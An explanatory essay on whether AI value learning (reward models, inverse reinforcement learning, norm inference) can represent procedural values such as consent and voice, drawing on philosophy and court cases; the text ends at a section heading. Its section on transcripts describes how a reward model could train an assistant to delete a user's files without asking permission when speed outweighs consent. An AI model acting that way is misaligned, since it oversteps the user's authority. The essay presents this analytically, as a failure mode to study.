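# Representing consent, voice and other procedural values in AI value learning

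## Procedural values and how machines learn values

A procedural value is a moral concern with how people make a decision, apart from its results. For example, a town council might publish a plan to close a residential road to through traffic, invite residents to a meeting and read their submissions before voting for the closure, or it might vote for the closure without asking anyone. Even if the road closed on the same day in both cases, with the same effects on traffic, accidents and air quality, many people would say that the council did something wrong by not asking anyone. AI systems increasingly act on values that developers infer from human choices and ratings. Whether these learned values can include procedural ones is a question for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values.

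Everything that happens once the barriers are up is the same in both versions, so any score that depends only on this is the same too, even with more data about traffic. A function can score the two versions differently only if the procedure is one of its inputs. An outcome signal is a score that depends only on the result reached. A procedure signal is a score that changes when the way of deciding changes but the result stays the same.

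Courts already judge how a decision was made separately from whether the resulting policy works. In May 2025 England's High Court ruled on Lambeth Council's 18-month trial of restrictions on through traffic in West Dulwich, south London. A residents' group had compiled a 53-page document arguing that cars would move to congested boundary roads. According to BBC News' *Low-traffic neighbourhood unlawful*, the judge held that the council's failure to consider the document made its decision unlawful. The ruling did not concern the scheme's effectiveness or impact, according to BBC News' *Lambeth LTN to be removed immediately, court rules*, which reported the court's later order to remove the scheme.

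### Consent and voice

Consent is permission from a person who is informed, competent and free to refuse, and who can usually withdraw it. Medical ethics has worked out these conditions in the most detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes consent as permission to do a particular thing under a particular description, so a man who agrees to a cancer examination has not agreed to whatever else the doctor may have in mind.

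Each condition raises difficulties. Information might mean that the doctor disclosed the facts or that the patient understood them, and patients don't always understand what they are told. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many participants in drug trials fail to appreciate that they might receive a placebo. Legal standards also differ on which facts matter, whether those doctors customarily mention, those a reasonable patient would find relevant, or those the particular patient would. Competence is the capacity to decide, and when a patient lacks it, the authority may pass to an advance directive or a proxy. Coercion, roughly a threat to make someone seriously worse off unless they agree, removes the freedom to refuse. That freedom can also be missing without a spoken threat, as when a doctor recruits her own patient for her own study and the patient has good reason to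 fear worse care if he declines. A patient who agreed repeatedly and then changed her mind has not consented, and research participants have a specific right to withdraw from a study at any point.

Freedom to refuse is a modal property, meaning a fact about what could have happened. A signed consent form may look the same whether or not the patient could have refused. Actual consent also differs from hypothetical consent, which is what a person would agree to if asked. Doctors sometimes appeal to "presumed consent" when they treat an unconscious stranger. On the more defensible reading, this means only that the patient would have agreed if able.

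Voice is the chance for affected people to state their views before a decision, whether or not they prevail. It is weaker than control. A referendum on the road would give the residents control, and a rule that every household must agree would give each household a veto. A hearing gives them only voice, though psychologists have found in experiments that people can value a hearing even when it has no effect on the decision.

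The West Dulwich judgment shows that voice, in the legal sense, requires decision-makers to consider what people said before deciding, not just to let them speak. *High Court Finds West Dulwich Low Traffic Neighbourhood Unlawful* (2025), a summary by the winning barrister's chambers, FTB Chambers, reports that 67.5% of respondents opposed the proposals, but none of the three grounds of challenge was that the majority should have had its way. The judge also rejected the complaint about how the council had run the consultation, because he did not think its shortcomings were grave enough. But he found no sign that the officers had the residents' document in mind when they wrote their report. Residents could comment again before the scheme became permanent, but this did not help the council.

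### Why a procedure can matter

A council that listens to residents at a hearing will probably draw up a better plan, because they know where children cross and which side street will take the diverted cars. If that is the only reason to listen, the hearing is worth only as much as the improvement it brings. *Measuring the right thing* (2025), a paper on how to choose metrics for assessing the impact of AI systems, says that if all we need to know about a procedure is the kind of outcomes it leads to, we need only measure the outcomes, and a separate idea of procedural justice is superfluous. The paper presents this only as a conditional, and recommends keeping outcome and procedure apart for now because the theory that would merge them is controversial.

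The other possibility is that the procedure matters in itself, and medical consent is a good test case. The simplest argument for asking patients is that it protects them, because they usually know their own good best and care about it more than their doctors do. But sometimes they are wrong, and everyone around them can see it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a case that may become common, in which patients refuse treatments that reliable algorithms or large language models predict they would be glad to have had. If protection were the only reason to ask, there would be less reason to ask as the predictions improved. Yet most people think a doctor must not force a transfusion on a competent Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood on religious grounds, even to save her life, and protecting her health can hardly be the reason they think so.

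Public trust also has trouble explaining why consent is required. Forced treatment would shake confidence in doctors if it came to light, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that it would be odd if the need for consent depended on how chemically traceable the drug is. Respect for autonomy, the usual non-instrumental explanation, also has gaps. A patient who refuses surgery because he has misunderstood the facts is not deciding autonomously, but surgeons still may not operate on him by force. The requirement of consent seems firmer than any single explanation of it, which is a problem for anyone hoping to derive it from a simpler value and give a machine only that value.

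The philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), sorted procedures by their relation to just results:

- Perfect procedural justice: there is an independent standard for a fair result and a procedure sure to reach it. Two people share a cake, one cuts and the other chooses, and each gets at least half by his or her own estimate.
- Imperfect procedural justice: there is an independent standard, but no feasible procedure is sure to meet it. A criminal trial ought to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and no set of rules achieves this every time.
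- Pure procedural justice: there is no independent standard, and a fair procedure makes the result fair, whatever it is, provided that people actually follow the procedure. Rawls's example is a lottery.

An outcome signal can in principle be used to grade the cake-cutting and the trial, since somebody who knew the right answer could compare it with the result. The lottery has no right answer independent of the draw. The same ticket can win a fair draw or a rigged one, so the winner's name is no evidence of whether the draw was fair. The road closure doesn't fit neatly with any of these three cases. Some traffic plans are better than others, whoever draws them up, but the residents' complaint that nobody listened would still be valid even if the council happened to pick the best plan.

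### How value learning works

Value learning means inferring what people value from their choices, ratings or statements, so that an AI system can act on those values. Much of it grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a system (the "agent") learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. At each step the agent is in a state, which describes its current situation. It takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state.

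Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and infers a reward that would make it optimal, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and produces behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised all the reward functions for which a given way of acting is optimal. More than one reward can fit the same behaviour, so a council that holds a hearing before every closure may value its residents' voice or may only fear the courts. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) adds, drawing on the distinction between facts and values, that what people do is not by itself a guide to what anyone ought to do, because people can be mistaken.

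Machines can also learn values from people's judgements. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed raters pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of an agent playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot. Raters marked one clip as better, called them equal, or declined to compare them. The researchers fitted a neural network to these comparisons and trained the agent to maximise the network's score, while raters continued to supply new comparisons. The raters gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. About an hour of their time was enough to teach the robot a backflip, for which it is unclear how to write a reward by hand.

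The fitted network is a reward model: a model trained on human judgements that scores behaviour and then serves to train another system. For language models, the items that raters compare are usually two answers to the same prompt. The standard formula, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presents it, turns two scores into a probability:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

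Here r(a) is the score of answer a. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula assumes that only differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. It also assumes that preferences are transitive, so someone who prefers a to b and b to c will probably prefer a to c. Both assumptions fail in practice, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical survey of these methods.

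Suppose raters compare a matched pair, which is two cases identical except for one feature, used to show whether a judgement depends on that feature. In case a, the council closes the road after a hearing, and in case b it closes the road without one. If 73% of raters prefer a, the fitted r(a) will be about one point higher than r(b). The gap measures how consistently raters chose the hearing, but not why they chose it. Raters who think hearings lead to better roads raise r(a) relative to r(b), and so do raters who think residents have a right to speak. If the written descriptions leave out the hearing, a and b are the same text and get the same score, whatever the raters care about.

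Once developers have a reward model, they use it in place of the environment's reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the second system, often a language model, until it produces answers that score highly.

What such a score can express depends on how much of the past it takes as input. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions that led to a result. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that Markov rewards are standard in reinforcement learning, and that it is unclear whether rewards over whole trajectories are reasonable to learn, because the number of possible trajectories grows so quickly with their length.

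A Markov reward can fail to capture a preference about procedure, as in the road example. In week one the council either holds a hearing or waits, and in week two it either closes the road or leaves it open. Suppose the residents want a hearing if the road is going to close and are indifferent to one if it stays open, and that the week-two state records only that the road is still open. A Markov reward assigns some number h to the hearing, w to waiting, c to closing the road and k to keeping it open, and a trajectory's score is the sum of its two numbers. Ranking a closure after a hearing above a closure without one requires h + c > w + c, so h must be greater than w. Ranking the two trajectories that leave the road open as equals requires h + k = w + k, so h must equal w, which contradicts the first requirement. Abel and colleagues proved the general result that Markov rewards cannot express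 some orderings of trajectories. In this small case, a designer can solve the problem by recording in the week-two state whether the hearing took place.

Reward models differ in how much they score at once. Christiano and colleagues showed raters a whole clip, but their network scored each moment separately and summed the scores. A typical reward model for text gives one score to the prompt and full answer together, so any fact about the procedure that the text mentions can in principle affect the score.

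### Three meanings of "process"

Writers on AI use "process" for three different things, and an argument about one of them often gets mistaken for an argument about another.

Procedural values, in the sense relevant to consent and voice, concern how a decision-maker treats the people a decision affects. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) describes this treatment through three questions: whether the criteria were disclosed, whether the decision reflected the perspectives of those concerned, and whether they could object. In its example, a hiring system recommends applicants from each group in matching proportions but still treats them wrongly, because they have no way to correct a result.

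Machine-learning engineers more often use "process" to mean the steps of a model's reasoning. A process reward model, as Lambert defines it, scores each step in a chain of written reasoning, whereas an outcome reward model learns only from whether the final answer was correct. A model could reason correctly from traffic counts to the conclusion that the road should close, and get the top score at every step, without ever addressing whether to ask the residents.

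Political philosophers who write about fair procedure in AI tend to mean the process of choosing a system's values. Gabriel argues that the central challenge is to find fair processes for deciding which values to encode, since people will continue to disagree about the true moral theory. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes "fair process" views, on which alignment requires agreement on a decision procedure that stakeholders regard as legitimate, rather than on a single set of values. Some of this work responds to a worry about coercion. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) suggests that when an AI system refuses a user's request because of norms the user rejects, the people who set those norms may be indirectly coercing the user. Choosing values fairly would answer that worry, but it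 wouldn't guarantee residents a hearing when a system makes decisions that affect them. For example, a citizens' assembly could fairly adopt values that direct a planning system to reduce accidents but don't mention hearings.

### Four views

Gabriel points out that reinforcement learning fits most easily with moral theories that maximise something over time. It is less obvious how to make it respect rights, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a good total. There are four competing views on how to build procedural values into such systems. The first is that the procedure should count as part of the outcome, so that a hearing or a free refusal adds to the score alongside results such as safer streets. The second is that consent and similar requirements should be explicit rules that a high score cannot override. The third is that the system should model what the affected people would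 agree to and act on that. The fourth is that the system, or the people who run it, must actually ask them.

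## The view that a procedure can be counted as part of the outcome

The description of an outcome can include the hearing held before the barriers go up. Anyone who cares about the hearing can then score that description higher and still choose whatever scores best. If that works, neither a theory of value nor a system that learns one needs special machinery for consent and voice, only a full enough account of what happened.

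### Culmination and comprehensive outcomes

The economist Amartya Sen supplied the terms for this idea in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), which distinguishes the culmination outcome, the final state of affairs, from the comprehensive outcome, which also includes the process of choice and the identity of the chooser. In his example, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host steered her to the most comfortable chair, but when left to choose for herself, she sits elsewhere because she doesn't want to grab the best seat. Her preferences look inconsistent if an outcome includes only who sat where, but she is choosing the outcome she likes best if being given the comfortable chair and taking it count as different outcomes.

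Medical consent has the same structure. An operation with the patient's permission and the same operation without it may leave the same scar and the same years of life, but they are different comprehensive outcomes, and a maximiser can rank one above the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, it is now standard for an act's outcome to include everything that would be the case if someone performed it. That includes the act itself, so breaking a promise is part of the outcome of breaking it. Utilitarians have tended to look only at what an act causes, because they held that only pleasure and pain matter.

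### Diamond's coin toss

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond published a case in which people value something that seems to be missing from every outcome. He was criticizing John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism, which started from the theory of rational choice under uncertainty. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, present the problem with one donated kidney and two patients, A and B, who need it equally, would gain equally from it and have waited equally long. Many people think the doctor should toss a coin rather than simply give the kidney to A.

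| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a fair coin | A gets the kidney | B gets the kidney |
| Give it to A | A gets the kidney | A gets the kidney |

Suppose the kidney is worth 1 whoever gets it. In expected utility theory, an option's value is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability, so the toss is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. Giving the kidney straight to A is also worth 1. The two options tie whenever the patients' gains are equal. This follows from State Dominance, the principle that two options are equally good if they lead to equally good outcomes however the world turns out. Anyone who thinks the toss is better has to give up that principle or deny that the outcomes in the table are equally good.

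The philosopher John Broome took the second course. "A gets the kidney after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "A gets the kidney because the doctor picked A", much as earning a sum of money differs from stealing it. If each outcome of the toss is worth 1.2, the toss is worth ½ × 1.2 + ½ × 1.2 = 1.2, and handing the kidney to A is still worth 1. Broome's account of fairness gives a reason for the extra 0.2. *Treating Broome Fairly* explains that, in his theory, fairness means treating equal claims equally. A doctor with one kidney can do that only by withholding it from both patients. A toss leaves one claim unmet, but it at least gives both patients the same chance.

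People's preference for the toss shows that the label is worth something to them, but not how much, since 1.01 would explain the preference as well as 1.2 does. Measuring its worth would require asking people to trade fairness against benefit. Suppose the doctor could instead give A, without a toss, a better kidney that would not suit B. If people are indifferent between that and the toss when the better kidney is worth 1.2, the fairness of the toss is worth 0.2 to them. If a similar figure held for hospital beds and school places, researchers could use the relabelling to predict choices as well as to justify them afterwards.

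Bradley and Stefánsson warn that relabelling may also lead to contradictions, and one is easy to construct in Leonard Savage's version of decision theory. There, an option is an assignment of outcomes to states of the world, and a rational person can rank all such assignments. One of them puts "A gets the kidney after a fair toss" under both heads and tails, but a toss that A wins whichever way the coin lands isn't fair. The original toss was fair because B would have got the kidney on tails, so the label under heads depends on the outcome assigned to tails. Fairness here is a modal property, like the freedom to refuse, and it fits awkwardly into a description of one result.

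Bradley and Stefánsson prefer to let people value chances directly. If a 50% chance of the kidney is worth 0.6 to each patient rather than 0.5, the toss is worth 1.2 in total, and the description of who got what stays the same. They find that few combinations of attitudes to risk and inequality can plausibly support the preference for the toss, and that a theory in which people can value chances does better than its rivals. This approach still counts the procedure in the score, but whoever assigns the score must know what the chances were.

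### When relabelling goes too far

*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) retells another of Sen's examples, in which a guest chooses between two desserts and leaves the other for the host. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, an orange over a small apple, and, out of politeness, the small apple over the big one. These choices form a cycle, which violates transitivity. Including politeness in the descriptions of the options removes the violation, because taking the big apple and leaving the host the small one is ruder than taking it and leaving an orange.

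In Broome's example, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. He can defend these preferences as consistent by counting staying at home as two different outcomes: staying at home when he could have gone to Rome, which is pleasant, and staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering, which feels cowardly. Anyone with circular preferences can do the same. If any difference between two situations is enough to create a new outcome, no pattern of choice is ever inconsistent, and requiring people to be consistent does not limit what they can choose.

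Broome therefore proposed a rule for when relabelling is legitimate: two outcomes count as different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He also considered letting people draw whatever distinctions they like but requiring them to be indifferent between outcomes when the difference gives no rational ground for a preference. On either version, "with the patient's permission" can easily justify a preference, but "with a blue consent form" cannot. But someone has to decide that permission is a rational ground for preference before it can go into the outcome, so the score records a judgement about procedure that was made independently of it.

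James Dreier, a philosopher who wanted to avoid such a strong standard of rationality, suggested asking whether Maurice cares about the relation between staying at home and the climb he turned down. One sign would be that he ranks staying at home when the alternative was Rome above mountaineering, although he could never face that choice. Mamou objects that a person with good reasons for circular preferences can fail this test, and that someone can pass it for reasons unrelated to the circle. Dreier's approach appeals to anyone who wants to learn people's values without correcting them, but it depends on their answers about choices that cannot occur, which are harder to collect than ordinary choices and probably less reliable.

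### Recasting moral theories as rankings

Relabelling the coin toss is a small example of consequentialising a moral theory. Consequentialism, in the broad sense, judges acts by how their outcomes rank. To consequentialise a theory that doesn't look consequentialist is to find a ranking of outcomes that gives the same verdicts about which acts are right. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes a passage from Dreier that gives the basic method, which is to take whatever features of an act the theory treats as relevant and build them into the act's consequences. A duty to keep promises, for example, becomes a ranking on which a broken promise is a bad consequence. If the duty is absolute, the ranking puts avoiding broken promises ahead of everything else. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that any plausible theory can be recast in this way.

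Some philosophers do this because they find consequentialism attractive but want a version without its most shocking implications. Others want to show that the division between consequentialists and their opponents is empty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seth Lazar has a practical motive: decision theory has good tools for acting on imperfect information, and he can use them only if his theory of duties takes the form of a ranking. An engineer whose algorithm maximises a number is in much the same position. For this purpose, the ranking only has to put permissible acts above impermissible ones, without explaining why an act is wrong. The simplest way to construct it is to start from a list of permissible acts.

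Brown argues that even this modest aim cannot be achieved for some theories. He defines consequentialism broadly, as the view that an act is right exactly when the complete world it brings about is best on a single ranking. He proves that a theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions: no moral dilemmas, dominance and agent neutrality.

The condition of no moral dilemmas means that at least one option is always permissible. Suppose a theory holds that overriding a refusal is always wrong, and an engineer must release floodwater onto one of two farms whose owners both refuse. On this theory, whatever she does is wrong. But any ranking of the two options puts one first or ties them, so at least one is permissible. Brown doesn't believe in moral dilemmas and counts it in consequentialism's favour that it rules them out. People who think the engineer owes someone an apology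 even if she chose well may be less sure that this is an advantage.

Dominance means that if x is right and y is wrong when both are available, y can't be right in any other situation where x is available. Theories that require only a good enough result can break this condition. In Brown's example, an act is right if it produces at least 80% of the well-being of every alternative. With options worth 80, 100 and 120, the threshold is 96, so the option worth 100 is right and the option worth 80 is wrong. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the threshold drops to 80 and both are right. A duty to consult as widely as is practicable could break dominance in the same way, since how much consultation is enough would depend on what else the council could have done.

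Agent neutrality means that the right choice from a given set of worlds doesn't depend on who is choosing. This is the condition that matters most for consent, because many people think that each of us has a special duty not to override a refusal ourselves. Paul Hurley's *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) goes further than Brown, arguing that even standard rivals to consequentialism, such as Kantian ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics, resist consequentializing.

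### One violation to prevent five

Suppose a laboratory wants blood of a rare type. Six patients have it, and all six have refused to give a sample. A sample from just one of them, who is in the care of a nurse called Ann, would be enough for the laboratory. If Ann doesn't take it, five other nurses will each take a sample from one of the other five patients. The six violations are equally serious. Many people think Ann should still respect her patient's refusal.

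Counting consent as part of the outcome doesn't give this answer. If every violation subtracts 10 points, taking the sample scores −10 and refusing scores −50, so Ann should take it. Raising the penalty to 1,000 points changes the scores to −1,000 and −5,000 but not their order. Ranking violations ahead of all other considerations doesn't help either, since five are still worse than one. Robert Nozick, whom Brown cites, called this kind of view a "utilitarianism of rights". He contrasted it with treating rights as side constraints, which limit what a person may do even when breaking one would reduce the total number of violations.

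The usual repair lets the ranking differ from person to person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case in which Abe could break one promise to stop two other people from breaking theirs. A bystander has no good reason to prefer that Abe keep his word if two other promises are broken as a result. Abe does, on this account, because he has a special responsibility for his own promises. In Ann's case, suppose a violation by Ann subtracts 60 points in her ranking and a violation by anyone else subtracts 10. Taking the sample now scores −60, while refraining allows five violations by others and scores −50, so she refrains. With seven other nurses the scores would be −60 and −70, and she would take it. For the prohibition to hold whatever the number, her ranking must put avoiding her own violation above preventing any number of violations by others.

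Even that is not enough if the violations she could prevent are her own. Suppose Ann knows that unless she takes her patient's blood today, she will give in to pressure next week and take samples from the other five herself. If each violation weighs 60 points, taking the blood scores −60 and refraining scores −300, so by her ranking she should take the blood. To avoid this result, the ranking must also vary with time, so that a violation she commits now weighs more than five she would commit later. If the present violation weighs 400 points and each later one 60, she refrains. Next week each of the other five will weigh 400, so Ann will rank the same histories differently than she does today. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, Schroeder (2017) says that value that varies with both agent and time makes the programme of recasting theories possible, and then asks whether we should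 recast them even if we can.

Brown does not think a theory that gives each person a separate ranking counts as consequentialism as he defines it. One might say that everyone should maximise a single thing, the good relative to oneself, just as one might say that two runners who both want to win a race have the same goal. Brown represents this formally by ranking pairs, each made up of a world and a person. But what Ann should do depends only on how the pairs that contain her compare with one another, not on how they compare with another nurse's. Many different rankings therefore fit the same conduct, and no single one could be called the good. He concedes that if we consider only choices that people could really face, two people might never face the same set of worlds, and agent neutrality would then rule nothing out.

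Christopher Howard also objects that such a ranking gives the wrong reason for Ann's restraint. It bases her restraint on a self-indulgent preference for keeping her own hands clean, when the reason ought to lie with the patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the reply that Ann's duty to respect her patient could be what requires her to prefer the outcome in which she doesn't override the refusal. The ranking would then reflect a reason that comes from the patient. This answers the charge fairly well, but it means that respect for the patient has to come before the ranking, which is the same concession that Broome's rule required.

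Whether to call the result outcome-based is partly a matter of definition, but either way, a scorer that forbids Ann to take the blood needs information about who is acting and when. A human rater who compares two histories as an onlooker and picks the one with fewer violations gives the bystander's ranking. A system trained on enough such answers would take the blood. To teach it not to, raters would have to judge what the system did from its own position, rather than how well things turned out overall.

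### Transcripts as comprehensive outcomes

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to free up space on a laptop. In one transcript, the assistant lists some old video files, asks whether it may delete them, and does so after the user agrees. In another, it deletes the same files without asking. The disk ends up in the same state, but a language-model reward model that takes the whole transcript as input has the question and the reply too, so it scores what Sen calls comprehensive outcomes. It also avoids the difficulty that a Markov reward had with the council's hearing, because its input includes the earlier steps.

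An advantage of this view is that developers don't have to define permission in advance or build a detector for it. If raters prefer transcripts in which the assistant asks, training can raise the score of asking, and the model may extend the preference to cases nobody wrote down, such as asking before sending an email in the user's name.

Other methods of value learning use the same general approach with more structure. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adopt an explicitly consequentialist view of values and observe that most work on value-aware agents does too. They give each value its own component of the reward and describe a person's value system as a set of weights on those components. They tested their algorithms, which learn from demonstrations and from comparisons between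 trajectories, in simulations of firefighting and of route choice in a road network. Such a model could include consent as one more component.

A weighted sum allows anything in it to be traded for enough of something else. If consent has a weight of 2 and each minute saved has a weight of 1, skipping the request for consent scores higher whenever it saves more than two minutes. Giving consent a higher weight raises that threshold but doesn't remove it. People who hold this view and people who think consent needs explicit rules disagree about whether consent should be open to such trade-offs at all.

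A reward model that scores transcripts may make a similar trade-off that nobody chose. Suppose, as in the relabelled coin toss, that the transcript in which the assistant asks permission scores 1.2 and the other scores 1. Under the standard formula, a gap of 0.2 corresponds to raters choosing the assistant that asks about 55% of the time. If the same model adds 0.3 for finishing sooner, training against its scores will teach the assistant not to ask. The information about permission was in the model's input, but the model gave it too little weight. It could also give weight to the wrong thing, such as the courteous phrasing that usually accompanies a request for permission, and only tests of what models weigh can rule that out.

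The emptiness objection also has a counterpart here. A network that takes in every word can treat any difference between two transcripts as a difference in outcome, including the user's name or an exclamation mark after "yes". Fitting scores to raters' comparisons does not enforce Broome's rule, because any distinction that helps predict their choices can affect the score, whether or not it is a rational ground for preference. Developers can supply some of the missing judgement with matched pairs of transcripts, whose scores should differ when only the permission differs and stay close when only an irrelevant detail does.

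A transcript also contains much less than what philosophers mean by an outcome. Brown's outcomes are complete worlds, and a complete description of Ann's hospital would settle whether each patient was free to refuse. A transcript contains only what somebody typed or a program logged. A user who could have said no and an employee whose manager has told her to approve every request can both type "Yes, go ahead." Without further evidence in the input, such as the manager's instruction or a log of what happened when someone refused earlier, both replies will get the same score.

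## The view that consent needs explicit rules

When a patient refuses an operation, the surgeon rules it out, however much good it would do, and looks for the best remaining option. Supporters of explicit rules want AI systems to treat consent the same way. An explicit rule is a condition, written in words or logic, that developers can read and that removes options before the system compares scores. The technical argument for such rules is that a learned reward can't represent some facts about consent, such as what a patient said an hour ago or whether she could have refused. The moral argument is that no benefit should outweigh a refusal, but even a reward that represented all these facts would let a large enough benefit do so.

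### What behaviour leaves out

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, criticised a proposal to align AI with human values through inverse reinforcement learning. They argued that people judge conduct by intentions, reasons, norms and counterfactuals (what the person would have done had things been different), and that a reward inferred from behaviour represents none of these explicitly. In their example, someone opens a fire hydrant. The same act could be meant to put out a fire or to cool off the neighbourhood's children in a heat wave, and during a drought it might also break a rule against using water.

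Consent depends heavily on counterfactuals. Suppose one nurse puts down a syringe because the patient said no, and another puts it down because the vial is empty. An observer who records only their movements gets the same data from both, although the second nurse would have gone ahead if the vial had been full. The opposite problem arises when people follow the same norm but behave differently. Arnold and colleagues describe two such people who respond to someone in pain, one by calling a nurse and the other by rushing over to hold the person's hand.

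A learner also picks up the faults of whoever it watches. Arnold and colleagues describe a simulated shop in which an agent can buy a trinket for $30 or steal it. The trinket is worth $60 to the agent, and getting caught costs $100. Buying gains the agent $30, and stealing gains it 60 − 100p dollars on average, where p is the chance of getting caught, so stealing pays better when p is below 30%. A system that learns its values from such an agent will learn to shoplift. A system that learns explicit rules by watching thieves faces the same danger, but a person can read a rule that permits theft and delete it.

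These criticisms have less force against rewards learned from people's judgements. If a description includes the nurse's reason for putting down the syringe, a rater can take that reason into account.

### The care robot

The same three researchers, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), then built a small test of consent in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*. They simulated a robot that should care for a sick person if and only if the person currently wants care. She signals only occasionally that she wants care or no longer does, and the robot must act on her latest signal until she gives a different one.

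The state consists of three propositions: careGiven (the robot gave care at the previous step), consentGiven (the person is signalling consent now) and consentWithdrawn (the person is signalling withdrawal of consent now). The two signals never occur together, so there are six possible states. At each step the robot either gives care or doesn't, and each signal has a probability of 0.1. About 80% of steps therefore have no signal, and at those steps the state does not include the person's last signal.

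The researchers wrote the rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events:

G[(consentGiven → ((X careGiven) U consentWithdrawn)) ∧ (consentWithdrawn → ((¬X careGiven) U consentGiven))]

Here G means "now and at every later step", X means "at the next step" and U means "until". The arrow means "if … then", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". In words, once the person consents, the robot gives care until she withdraws consent, and once she withdraws it, the robot gives no care until she consents again.

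In each of 500 trials, a planner that followed this rule produced 30 trajectories of 30 steps. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm inferred a reward from them, and a robot that maximised this reward then produced 30 more trajectories of the same length. In every trial, the robot did the wrong thing on 30% to 70% of steps, about as often as if it had chosen at random. It either gave care without consent or withheld care that the person wanted.

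Kasenberg and colleagues attribute the problem to a lack of memory. The right action depends on the last signal, which the state usually doesn't contain, and a robot that maximises a Markov reward chooses its action from the current state alone. But their state happens to include careGiven, which records what the robot just did and can substitute for memory. The robot can obey the rule by giving care when it sees consent, stopping when it sees a withdrawal, and otherwise repeating its last action. It can learn this policy from a Markov reward that depends on both state and action and gives a reward of 1 for the right action in each of the six states and 0 for the wrong one.

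The learner failed because its reward could depend only on the state. The robot's action affects only careGiven in the next state, since the signals arrive at random whatever the robot does. Giving care therefore has the same expected reward just after a withdrawal as just after consent. A robot that maximises such a reward either always gives care or never does, unless the two options are exactly tied. Either policy is wrong about half the time, which fits the observed range. The experiment shows that this learner could not represent consent, but not that every Markov reward would fail in the same environment.

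Arnold and colleagues had already given a better example of the memory problem, in abstract symbols. A concrete version is a delivery robot that must shuttle between a ward and a laundry through a single hallway. The state records only the robot's current location. In the hallway, the correct direction depends on where the robot came from, so no policy without memory can choose correctly every time.

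The failure rate of a memoryless policy is at least 50%, not always 50% as Arnold and colleagues state. A robot that always turns towards the laundry is wrong every time after its first trip, since it comes out of the laundry and goes straight back in. If it turns towards the laundry with probability p, the long-run share of hallway visits on which it turns the wrong way is p² + (1 − p)². That share is 58% when p is 0.7 and reaches its minimum of 50% when p is 0.5. Some memoryless policy always maximises a Markov reward, so no Markov reward over these three locations can require the robot to alternate. A patient's refusal an hour ago poses the same problem if the present state doesn't include it.

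### Learning a rule instead of a reward

Kasenberg and colleagues propose norm inference, which looks for a logical formula that explains the observed behaviour. Software can turn any formula in linear temporal logic into an automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads events one at a time and changes state as it goes. The automaton's state serves as memory. For the care rule, it mainly has to distinguish "the last signal was consent" from "the last signal was a withdrawal". The planner pairs the state of the world with the state of the automaton, so it can choose the right action without looking further back.

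The algorithm favours short formulas that the demonstrations satisfy much better than random behaviour does. The comparison excludes empty rules such as "the robot either gives care or doesn't", which the demonstrations and random behaviour both satisfy perfectly. The algorithm measures how badly a trajectory breaks a formula by finding the set of time steps with the lowest total weight that can be deleted so that the remaining steps satisfy the formula. Later steps have less weight.

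The researchers intended this measure to penalize long violations more than short ones, but it can fail to do so when someone withdraws consent. Suppose a patient who had consented says stop, and the robot carries on for 20 steps. Deleting those 20 steps would repair the trajectory, but so would deleting the one step at which she said stop. The measure counts only the smallest repair, so ignoring her for 20 steps can carry the same penalty as ignoring her for two. Using norm inference for consent would require a measure that doesn't allow the refusal itself to be deleted.

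Kasenberg and colleagues did not run norm inference on the care task. They say the method could find the rule in principle, but that a formula this complex would take a long time to find. They tested it instead on a 4 × 4 grid, where the demonstrator maximised random rewards and followed no norm. Over 50 trials, the inferred norms often led to nearly as much reward as the demonstrator collected. This is evidence that looking for norms does little harm when there are none, but it doesn't show that the method can learn a rule about consent from behaviour.

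The method also needs the propositions in advance. Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that inverse reinforcement learning usually starts from given features as well. The limitation is serious for consent because the formula treats consentGiven as true or false and tests none of the conditions for valid consent. A robot could follow the formula perfectly and still treat a confused patient's nod as permission, so something else has to establish whether consent exists.

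### Putting consent into the state

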